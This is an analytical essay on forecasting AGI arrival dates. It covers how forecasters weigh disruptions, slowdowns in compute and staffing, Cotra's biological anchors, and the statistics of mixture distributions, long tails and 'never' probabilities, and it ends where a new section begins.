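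The weight on disruption also needs recalculating whenever the baseline forecast changes. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of a disruption before the median date falls from about 17% (counting from December 2025) to about 10% (counting from April 2026). A forecaster who updated the technical model but kept the old weight would give too little probability to early dates.

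The main weakness of this method is that some disruptions depend on AI progress rather than on how much time has passed. A natural pandemic is about as likely in a year of slow progress as in a year of fast progress, but regulation may come sooner if AI advances faster. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also depended on AI progress, since each resulted from something its models had done.

Suppose that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's risks of regulation and AI-caused delay come entirely from the approach of AGI and so stay the same however soon it arrives, while war, pandemic and depression keep a constant yearly rate. The chance of disruption over a five-year path is then 45% instead of 22%. That is still an overestimate if the resulting pause would be short. A forecaster therefore has to decide what causes each disruption before converting its probability into a rate. War belongs partly in both groups,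 since China's claim to Taiwan long predates modern AI, but a race to AGI could give a rival another reason to attack.

### Weighting without a separate branch

Many forecasts allow for disruption without mentioning it explicitly. Lifland's December 2025 adjusted forecast for the Automated Coder has a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th percentile is only five years before it. A mixture with a small probability of disruption would have much the same shape. But his stated reasons were mainly technical, and his summary does not mention war or policy.

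The percentiles still limit how much disruption the forecast could contain. Only 10% of the probability falls after 2085, so any branch that prevents the Automated Coder until then can have a weight of at most 10%. Kokotajlo's forecast in the same AI Futures Project post sets a tighter limit. He kept his model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, giving about 9% to "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% to there being no AGI even in 2050. A disruption that rules out AGI until after 2050 can therefore have a weight of at most 6%. These limits apply only to long disruptions, so a war that delays AI by five years could have a much larger weight in either forecast without adding much probability to these late dates.

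The tail of a forecast gives only an upper limit on the probability of lasting disruption, because ordinary technical difficulty can also cause long delays. If Lifland's last 10% consists entirely of futures in which coding is harder to automate than he thinks, his forecast includes no lasting disruption. A reader who wants to include it would then need to lower Lifland's probability of automation by each date. That correction would count disruption twice if Lifland has already allowed for it.

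An Astral Codex Ten post comes closer to identifying a cause. It gives a 75% chance that the diffusion gap, the time between capable AI and its widespread use, will last at least three years, and it attributes much of that chance to regulation. It does not specify how much, so a reader who expects lighter regulation cannot tell how far to lower the probability.

Surveys can ask for the weights directly, as the study by Karger and colleagues did, but its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe how far AI gets by 2030, not what holds it back. One participant might give slow progress a high probability because she expects a war over Taiwan, and another because he expects current methods to stop improving. The probability of slow progress is therefore an upper limit on the weight of any disruption severe enough to cause it by 2030. To separate disruptions from other causes of slow progress,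 a survey would have to ask for the probability of each disruption and the probability of slow progress if none occurs.

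## Stagnation and slowdown inside the baseline models

A forecast can be a mixture even if it assumes that nothing outside AI research goes wrong. Progress might speed up, hold steady or slow down, and each possibility can be a branch. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, for example, is conditional on no wars, pandemics or government slowdowns, but it still has a branch in which progress gradually slows.

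### Three growth patterns in one forecast

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models extrapolates the "time horizon" that METR measures. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 the best public figure was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes a little over 16 doublings.

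The answer then depends on whether the doubling time stays the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it does (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more (subexponential growth). Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. Their case for superexponential growth was partly that horizons had recently doubled every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019, though they acknowledged that the recent trend came from few data points. They also thought that an AI able to do one-month tasks might need to learn relatively little to do two-month tasks.

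With Lifland's central values, the growth pattern alone moves the date by eleven years:

| Growth pattern | Lifland's weight | Time needed from March 2025 | Ten-year horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 37 months | Spring 2028 |
| Exponential | 45% | 73 months | Spring 2031 |
| Subexponential | 10% | 168 months | Spring 2039 |

The full simulation gives earlier dates, partly because it also models AI speeding up AI research. In the subexponential branch, the sixteenth doubling takes about 19 months instead of 4.5, but the horizon keeps growing. This branch therefore adds a long delay but no probability that the milestone is never reached.

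### The slowdown after 2028

Lifland and Jurkovic's second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI masters a set of AI research tasks and adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. Every run includes a slowdown, with compute growth halving from 2029 because companies may be unable to keep raising their investment so quickly. If there is no superhuman coder by about 2028, the number of human researchers also starts growing more slowly. Lifland and Jurkovic simplify this by halving the progress that people contribute.

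AI assistance reduces the second effect. Suppose people and AI together make progress three times as fast as people would alone. Halving the human contribution cuts the speed to 1.5 if AI multiplies what people do, but only to 2.5 if AI's contribution adds to theirs. Lifland and Jurkovic take the geometric mean of the two, about 1.9, so progress slows by roughly a third.

A slowdown like this can keep the most likely year in place while the median moves. When a critic varied the starting time horizon in the first model, the medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, but the most likely year stayed around 2027–2028. Lifland replied in 2025 that this was reasonable, because he expected growth in compute and research staff to slow in about 2029.

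To see why, suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 is unsure how much more progress the milestone needs. Measured in years of progress at the current speed, she gives 4% to the first year's worth, 8% to the second, 10% to the third, 12% each to the fourth and fifth, and 10% to the sixth. If the speed never changes, the most likely years are 2029 and 2030, and the median is in 2031. If the speed halves from 2029, each later year's worth of progress takes two calendar years, so its probability is split between them and no year after 2028 gets more than 6%. The most likely year becomes 2028, which still has 10%, but the median moves to late 2033. With the same slowdown, a more optimistic colleague who gives 8%, 14%, 16% and 12% to the first four years' worth also has 2028 as the most likely year, but a median at the end of 2030.

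Besides the slowdown, the superexponential branch probably contributed to the pattern in Lifland's model. In that branch, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, which is 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With those numbers, every superexponential run reaches its target before the end of 2028, however short the starting horizon. Starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes adds 27 months to an exponential run but only four months to a superexponential one. Lifland conceded that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short, since anyone who assumes such a short horizon should also think superexponential growth less likely.

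His revision of May 2025 addressed this. Growth now starts out superexponential in only 25% of runs of the time-horizon model, and the chance of switching to superexponential growth rises as the horizon lengthens. That change moved the model's median five months later, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved it another 13 months. New schedules for compute and staff growth had no effect on that median but added two and four months to the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. In total, the median moved by 18 months in the time-horizon model and 15 months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, while the most likely years moved by a year at most.

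### By 2030 or much later

An expected slowdown is central to some forecasters' arguments. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026), Benjamin Todd argues that AI has improved so quickly because companies have rapidly increased the computing power and the number of researchers devoted to it, and that neither can keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. Either AI becomes capable enough by then to pay for its own growth and do much of its own research, or progress slows. The yearly chance of reaching AGI should therefore be highest in the next few years and fall after about 2028–2032.

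Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, reached a similar conclusion in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, with a factor of about 1.4 coming from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending. If spending stops rising, growth falls to about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth expected from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050. A commenter thought that chip production would keep expanding and that 1.56-fold a year was more realistic, which would shorten the time needed from 22 years to 17.

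Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms, and that researchers improve A by running experiments. If E is the computing power they use for experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

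where β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, which settles down only when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, it follows that

growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises with 1% more effective compute. Because horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon.

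They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it would arrive seven years later than on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period, so the slowdown stretches the right tail of a forecast more than its early part.

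The exact delays now look too long, because they start from a trend in which horizons double every seven months, whereas 80,000 Hours estimates that they have doubled about every four months since 2024. On the faster trend, AI could do month-long tasks at 80% reliability in 2028, before most of the slowdown. The constant γ also rests on limited evidence. Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, horizons rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, but with some levelling off among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive.

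The yearly chance of AGI arriving may fall less sharply after 2030 than the slogan "by 2030 or much later" suggests. Assuming no major pause, Todd gives 40% to a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of fairly normal life. He warns that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points from day to day. If "fast" means by the end of 2029, AGI has about a 12% chance of arriving in each year until then and 5% in each year from 2030 to 2035. Part of that drop occurs because AGI may already have arrived by 2030. If it has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year falls only from about 15% to 11%. These weights also make AGI as likely to arrive from 2030 to 2035 as to arrive later or never.

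### The limits in 2026

Money now looks like a weaker limit than it did in 2025. *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that a training system that keeps up with the trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought companies probably could not afford without a transformative commercial success. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies had combined revenue of around $100 billion a year. That revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. Even if it only tripled each year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2028.

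Companies may still hesitate to commit the money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that they will check the returns on one generation of products before paying for the next, and that larger projects take longer to build. The costs may also be higher than Nesov first assumed. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of notes, he raised his estimate for one large OpenAI site from $25–30 billion to $40–45 billion after including the cost of buildings and power.

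Chip production is the most convincing limit, though it has not taken effect yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023 but still very fast, and Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power in a single quarter. This growth has been possible partly because AI chips have taken over factory capacity that used to make phone chips. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity, so their share can at most double.

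After that, output can grow only as fast as companies build new factories, and those depend on lithography machines from a single company, ASML. 80,000 Hours suggests that world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, the same figure Nesov's commenter reached. Growth that takes two years when computing power triples annually would then take five. Strong sales in 2026 are little evidence for or against this limit, because nobody expects it to apply before the spare capacity is gone.

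A shortage of electricity is easier to overcome. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as much computing would need 40% or more. Building that many power stations would take years and could run into regulation. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price to get it sooner.

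Training runs have been getting longer, but this smaller source of growth may end even earlier. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It expects runs to reach about nine months by 2027, beyond which extending them makes little economic sense. Companies could compensate by using more chips, if they can get them.

Research staff cannot keep growing indefinitely either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases would require 300,000 people, most of them good at AI research. 80,000 Hours expects hiring to start slowing in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then. If compute growth slows dramatically as well, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years.

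The turning point could still fall before or after 2030. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use the computing power they already have. Nesov now thinks the growth rate of one quantity has already peaked: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) that companies could practically use. He roughly estimates that this number grew tenfold from 2025 to 2026, and he expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four. That would be a gradual slowdown, with no sudden drop in growth at 2030.

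### What could keep the yearly chance high

The obvious reply is that researchers will find other ways to improve AI. In 2024, when larger training runs seemed to bring smaller gains, companies began training models to reason through problems, and progress sped up. 80,000 Hours counts a new source of progress like this every year or two, and a more fundamental advance about once a decade. Reasoning worked better than even Todd expected. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had nearly mastered the benchmark by September 2026.

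New algorithms may not fully make up for scarce computing power, though, because researchers need computing power to discover and test them. Nesov also argues that forecasters overestimate algorithmic progress by multiplying improvements that each matter for only a few years. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year and ten times as many oranges the next, it has not grown a hundred times as much fruit. A commenter replied that many important improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, have kept working at larger scales.

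AI that does research could also replace the missing staff. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, 4 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August estimate was lower, at about 2 times. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, though. If it takes half of their time, doing it ten times faster makes the whole job less than twice as fast.

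The disagreement is about whether AI research is short of researchers or of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only computing power matters, and their forecast would fail if AI researchers could make rapid progress without more chips. If they are right, millions of automated researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish, and the yearly chance of AGI would fall as compute growth slowed. If ideas and labour matter more, the chance could stay high or rise through the early 2030s. Forecasters who are unsure can assign a weight to each answer, which adds another mixture to the baseline.

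A new paradigm, a way of building AI that differs fundamentally from today's, would also change the calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection to Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, whose median was in the early 2050s. He argued that if existing methods really needed that long, researchers would probably find better ones first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he seems to have been right that AGI would come earlier than Cotra's median, but so far because existing methods have improved faster than she expected, not because a new paradigm has appeared.

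### Cotra's weighted estimates

Cotra's report was itself a mixture of scenarios, which differed in how much computing power AI would need. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. As Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* explains, she estimated how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it.

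Since nobody knew the requirement, Cotra used several estimates, or "anchors", and gave each a weight. The lifetime anchor started from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and led to a median requirement of about 10^28 operations. Three others assumed a brain-sized neural network and differed in the length of its training tasks. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, puts their requirements at about 10^32, 10^34 and 10^37 operations. Another anchor used all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10^23 operations. The lifetime anchor implied the earliest dates of those with published figures, but Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%.

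Epoch AI gives Cotra's combined result as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% is for later dates or never, even though the calculation includes no wars or pandemics. Cotra also published more aggressive and more conservative versions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance by 2036 as 45% in the aggressive version, 2% in the conservative version and 18% in the best guess.

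The choice of anchors had little effect on the central date, though it attracted much of the criticism. Astral Codex Ten found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only those that assume a human-sized brain and tasks of hours to days barely changes the estimates. The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but later data showed a threefold improvement a year. With smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

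At constant growth, that difference almost halves the time needed to reach any given amount of computing. It therefore moved every anchor's date earlier, and reweighting the anchors could not have corrected for it. Cotra had said that she had researched algorithmic progress less than any other part of the model, but she used a single best guess for it in each version of the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that she should have given such variables their own distributions, which would have left more probability on early dates.

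## How a mixture gets two peaks, a long tail or no end date

Two forecasters can give the same weights to the same branches and still draw very different curves, because the shape also depends on how far apart the branches are and how wide each one is. An invented forecast of AGI makes this easier to see. It has three branches, with dates counted in years from now:

| Branch | Weight | Median | 80% interval |
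|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 5 years | 2.6 to 9.5 years |
| Disruption | 35% | 30 years | 18 to 50 years |
| Never | 5% | None | None |

The baseline and disruption branches are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the normal bell curve. A lognormal branch can't put AGI in the past, and it stretches further to the right of its median than to the left. With median m and log standard deviation s, its density at t years is

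f(t) = exp(−(ln t − ln m)² / 2s²) / (t × s × √(2π)).

Here s is 0.5 for the baseline and 0.4 for the disruption branch. Multiplying each density by its weight and adding the two gives the curve for the whole forecast, in percentage points per year:

| Years from now | From the baseline | From disruption | Total | AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 20% |
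| 10 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 55% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 65% |
| 25 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 71% |
| 40 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 87% |
| 60 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94% |

The curve peaks at just under 4 years, falls to a trough near 15 and peaks again at about 25. The median, 8 years, lies between the peaks. Among futures in which AGI arrives, the mean arrival time is about 16 years, close to the trough. The never branch adds nothing to the density, but it keeps the last column from rising above 95%.

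### When two branches make two peaks

In the simplest case, two normal branches with equal weights and the same standard deviation make two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards further out. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint between them, so their sum dips there. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) gives a short proof. With means at −a and a and a standard deviation of 1, the second derivative at the midpoint has the same sign as a² − 1, so the midpoint is a local minimum when a is greater than 1.

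The rule applies to lognormal branches if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of time. If two equally weighted branches both have a log standard deviation of 0.5, the mixture has two peaks only when the natural logs of their medians differ by more than 1, so one median must be more than about 2.7 times the other. A baseline median of 5 years and a disruption median of 13 years would produce a single peak on that axis.

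*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) gives a condition that also covers unequal widths and weights. For log standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4, it implies that no choice of weights can produce two peaks unless the medians differ by a factor of more than 2.4. In the example, they differ by a factor of six.

Even widely separated branches can make a single peak if one of them has too little weight. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) considers two normal branches with equal standard deviations and means three standard deviations apart, and finds that the smaller branch needs a weight of about 20% to produce its own peak. The requirement falls quickly as the gap grows, and Ray and Lindsay's formula puts it at only 1.3% for a gap of four standard deviations. There is also a simple test. If w is the smaller weight and d is the gap in standard deviations,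 there are two peaks whenever

w × exp(d²/8) ≥ 1.

This condition guarantees that the curve is higher at both means than halfway between them. It is stricter than necessary, and requires a weight of at least 32% when the means are three standard deviations apart and 14% when they are four apart.

The number of peaks is also sensitive to the weights when the branches are skewed. *A multifactor regime-switching model for inter-trade durations in the limit order market* (2019) derives a condition for branches that follow the inverse Gaussian distribution, another common model of waiting times. The mixture has two peaks only if the weight lies between two limits set by the shapes of the branches.

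A wide branch may also fail to give the combined curve a second peak, because its probability is spread over so many years that it adds little to any one of them. Suppose the disruption branch keeps its median of 30 years and its weight of 35%, but its log standard deviation doubles to 0.8. Its 80% interval then runs from 11 to 84 years, and the combined curve in calendar years falls steadily after its first peak. This wider spread is probably closer to a real forecaster's uncertainty about the effects of a war or a treaty.

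More branches allow more peaks but don't guarantee them. According to *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017), a mixture of k normal branches along a single axis has at most k peaks. A forecast with separate branches for a pandemic, a war and a pause could have only one peak, especially if all three delay AGI by overlapping amounts.

### Calendar years and log time

When the example is plotted in calendar years, the second peak is only about a ninth as high as the first, although the disruption branch has more than half the baseline's weight. When the same probabilities are plotted on a logarithmic time axis, where each doubling of the wait takes up the same width, the second peak is about three quarters as high as the first.

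How clearly the second peak shows depends on the length of the intervals. The chance of AGI is 10% between years 10 and 20, 12% between years 20 and 30, and 9% between years 30 and 40, so the second peak is barely noticeable in ten-year intervals. If each interval is twice as long as the last, the chance is 25% for years 5 to 10, 10% for years 10 to 20, and 21% for years 20 to 40, so the last interval has about twice the probability of the one before it.

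The density in log time is the calendar density multiplied by t, so the curve becomes 4 times as high at year 4 and 25 times as high at year 25. The peaks also move from about 4 and 25 years to the branch medians of 5 and 30 years.

The choice of axis can also change the number of peaks. If the never branch keeps its 5% and the other two share the remaining 95%, the second peak disappears in calendar years when the weight on disruption falls below about 8.5%, but remains in log time until the weight falls below about 2.5%. A forecaster who gives disruption a 5% chance could therefore publish a graph with one peak in calendar years or two in log time.

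A calendar-year axis suits questions about particular dates, such as the chance of AGI during one government's term. A log axis is better for comparing branches whose delays differ by a large factor, but it squeezes the later decades together and can make a slow, spread-out branch look like a prediction of a particular period. Because the number of peaks can depend on the axis, it is a poor test of whether a forecaster takes disruption seriously. The weights and cumulative probabilities, which don't depend on the axis, are better evidence.

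### How much of the spread comes from the branches

The spread of a mixture comes partly from uncertainty about the date within each branch and partly from uncertainty about which branch is true. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is the sum of one term for each source.

For this calculation, leave out the never branch, which has no finite date. Let p1 and p2 be the weights of the other two branches, rescaled to sum to one, with means m1 and m2 and variances v1 and v2. Let m be the overall mean. For a date T drawn from the first branch,

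T − m = (T − m1) + (m1 − m).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because T is on average equal to m1 within that branch. The average squared distance from m is therefore v1 + (m1 − m)² in the first branch and v2 + (m2 − m)² in the second. Weighting the two results gives

variance = p1·v1 + p2·v2 + p1·p2·(m1 − m2)².

The first two terms are the variance within the branches, and the last is the variance between them. In the example, the rescaled weights are 63% and 37%, the means are 5.7 and 32.5 years, and the variances are 9 and 183. The variance within the branches is then 73 and the variance between them is 168, for a total of 241. About 70% of the total comes from not knowing whether a disruption will happen.

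The baseline's own spread contributes only 6 of the total variance of 241, so even perfect knowledge of how fast AI will progress if nothing goes wrong would remove less than 3% of the variance. Learning which branch is true would remove 70% on average.

The baseline still matters, because variance counts large errors much more heavily than small ones. Someone deciding what to do in the next five years may care a lot whether AGI would arrive in three years or seven, even though a four-year difference adds little to the variance compared with a thirty-year delay. The 70% figure is specific to the calendar scale. On the log scale, the difference between branches accounts for 78% of the variance.

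### Late dates and uncertain rates

The slowest branch with any weight eventually determines the tail. In the example, there is a 35% chance that AGI has not arrived after 20 years. The baseline contributes only 0.2 percentage points of this, the disruption branch 29.6, and the never branch 5. Doubling the baseline's chance of taking more than 20 years would add only 0.2 points to the total.

A long tail can also appear without any disruption, if the forecaster thinks that AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving but doesn't know what that chance is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. The probability of no AGI after 30 years is then

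0.5 × 0.80^30 + 0.5 × 0.99^30 = 37%.

Almost all of the probability of no AGI after 30 years comes from the branch with a 1% annual rate. If the forecaster instead used the average of the two rates, 10.5%, for every year, that probability would be less than 4%.

The same thing happens with a continuous range of rates. If the rate is λ, the probability of waiting longer than t is exp(−λt). Suppose λ follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with a density proportional to

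λ^(α−1) × exp(−βλ).

A small α puts more weight on rates near zero, and β sets the timescale in years. Averaging exp(−λt) over this distribution simply replaces β with β + t in the exponential, and the integral gives the survival function, the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t:

S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α = (1 + t/β)^(−α).

S(t) shrinks by the same percentage each year for any single rate, but by a smaller percentage each year for the mixture, because the futures in which the event hasn't happened yet are increasingly the ones with low rates. The mean wait is the area under S(t), which is β/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1 and infinite when α is 1 or less.

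One contributor to *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a discussion in which people posted AGI forecasts, used a rule that gives exactly this curve. The rule assumes a 50% chance that something will last at least as long again as it already has. The search for AGI had lasted 64 years by 2020, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field. The rule therefore gave a 25% chance of AGI within 21.3 more years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. The formula produces the same numbers with α = 1 and β = 64, and an 11% chance of no AGI within 500 years, close to the contributor's own estimate of 10%.

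Under this formula, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, but the mean wait is infinite. The infinite mean comes entirely from rates extremely close to zero, and 64 years without AGI provides little evidence about those rates. The infinite mean is therefore a better reason to be wary of using the mean than to believe that AGI is far away.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, also estimates the chance of AGI from the failed attempts so far, but uses more evidence to choose the starting assumptions and tries three definitions of an attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* reports a central estimate of 8% by 2036. The simple rule gives 20% for 2020 to 2036, so the results depend heavily on the assumed rates even when the method is similar.

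Mixing constant rates cannot create a second peak, however different the rates are. The density for each rate is highest at the start and falls from then on, so their weighted sum does too. Another contributor to *Forecasting thread AI timelines* objected that the simple rule therefore gave the next few months more probability than any later period of the same length. In 2020 there were good reasons to think AGI was not about to arrive, and the contributor suggested replacing the start of the curve with a bump some years later.

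### The chance that AGI never arrives

Survival statistics is the study of how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to happen. Ordinary survival models assume that everyone eventually experiences the event, but some cancer patients never relapse. Cure models are the standard way to allow for such cases. *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model* (2021) traces the most prominent kind to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952.

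Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the model as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Su(t),

where 1 − p is the share of patients who are cured and Su(t) is the share of the other patients who have not yet had the event. As t grows, Su(t) falls to zero and S(t) levels off at 1 − p. In the AGI example, the "cured" share is the never mass:

S(t) = 0.05 + 0.95 × Su(t).

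Here Su(t) is itself a mixture of the baseline and disruption branches. The matching F(t) levels off at 95%, so statisticians call it improper or defective. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) argues that the distinction is only a matter of terminology, because assigning the missing 5% to an infinite waiting time makes the full distribution add up to 100%. The mean is then infinite, as it is for any forecast with even a 0.1% chance that the event never happens.

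Never mass and a long delay look the same until enough time has passed. A patient who leaves a study without relapsing may be cured or may relapse later. To estimate the cured share reliably, the study has to continue past the last relapse. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. The full data end with more than a year without events, and the survival curve is flat there. When they cut off the data after one year, the curve is still falling and doesn't show where it will level off. They also cite a study of six cancer trials in which early estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in no predictable direction.

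One test they describe accepts a cure model only if the estimated cured share is above 2.5% and Su is less than 5% of the overall survival probability S at the end of the study. The AGI example would meet the second condition only after about 80 years, so even someone who could observe thousands of copies of the world would have to wait that long to separate the never branch from the slow one with this test. Forecasters can observe only one world, and AGI has not yet arrived in it. The probability they give to the never branch is therefore a judgement about extinction, permanent bans or the limits of technology, and no data on AI progress can confirm it.

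For most purposes the distinction matters little. If the 5% went to a branch with a median of 500 years instead, the forecast for the rest of this century would be practically the same. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues accept a similar looseness in studies where the event is death. Everyone eventually dies, so "cured" in these studies means that a patient's risk has become negligible after a long enough period.

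Forecasting tools sometimes combine the two as well. In the one used in the 2020 thread, participants entered a single probability that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never. One participant gave the two separately in writing, with 26% for after 2100 and 52% for never, which they thought would most likely be because humans go extinct or because we live in a simulation that someone stops running. That 78% lay beyond the right-hand edge of the graph, so the visible curve showed only the other 22% of the forecast.

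### The shape of published forecasts

Well-known forecasts usually have one peak and a long right tail. Kokotajlo's curve for TED-AI peaks in 2028, although he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030 and his 90th percentile falls after 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord's curve for transformative AI has a similar shape but is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to double the speed of technological progress and, if its goals were wrong, to take over the world.

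Another participant in the 2020 thread questioned how little probability Kokotajlo gave to AGI arriving after 2040. Kokotajlo replied that by then science might have stagnated, or a world war or other disaster might have derailed everything. He included these possibilities in one curve without giving each its own range of dates. They make the tail thicker without producing a peak when their probability is spread over many decades or assigned to "never".

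Published AI forecasts with two clear peaks are hard to find, though some may well exist. The closest example in the 2020 thread is Ben Pace's first forecast. He gave 10% to current methods reaching AGI fairly quickly, 60% to AGI in roughly the next fifty years, and 30% to a stable world in which nobody could build AGI alone and people took as long as they needed to make it safe. His curve rose again towards the end of the century, and a reader compared it to a bathtub. Part of this rise was a mistake, because Pace had entered some of the probability for after 2100 in the 2080–2100 interval. In his revised forecast, he gave 10% to 2070–2100 and 15% to a halt that lasted beyond 2100, and therefore beyond the end of the graph, through either a stable world or a catastrophe.

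Ethan Perez's forecast in the same thread combined two very different scenarios but had only one peak. He gave a 25% chance that existing methods would lead to AGI, probably between 2024 and 2037, and a 75% chance that it would require fundamental breakthroughs. Since nobody could predict when those would come, he spread their probability evenly over the century and put 15% after 2100. The total averages about 2.7% a year from 2024 to 2037 and 0.75% a year afterwards. An answer to the forum question *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* similarly attributes a bump to deep learning, because it should either succeed within a couple of decades or run into a serious obstacle. Brain simulation might produce another bump, but the need for a major scientific breakthrough doesn't, because the breakthrough could come at any time.

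Disruptions differ in the same way. A fixed ten-year moratorium that began soon would delay AI by a similar amount in many futures and could create a second peak. Wars and pandemics could begin in any year and last for very different lengths of time, so their effect on the curve would be more spread out.

A curve with one peak could therefore come from two overlapping groups or from one group with an unusual shape, as Ray and Lindsay note about data in general. Published percentiles don't settle the question either. A lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median as Ord's forecast would have a 90th percentile of 48 years, but his is 100. In the invented example, the matching lognormal has a 90th percentile of 21 years, but the actual figure is 46. Both tails reach about twice as far as the matching lognormal's, even though Ord's curve has one peak and the invented one has two.

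## Why the median, the mean and the most likely year mislead

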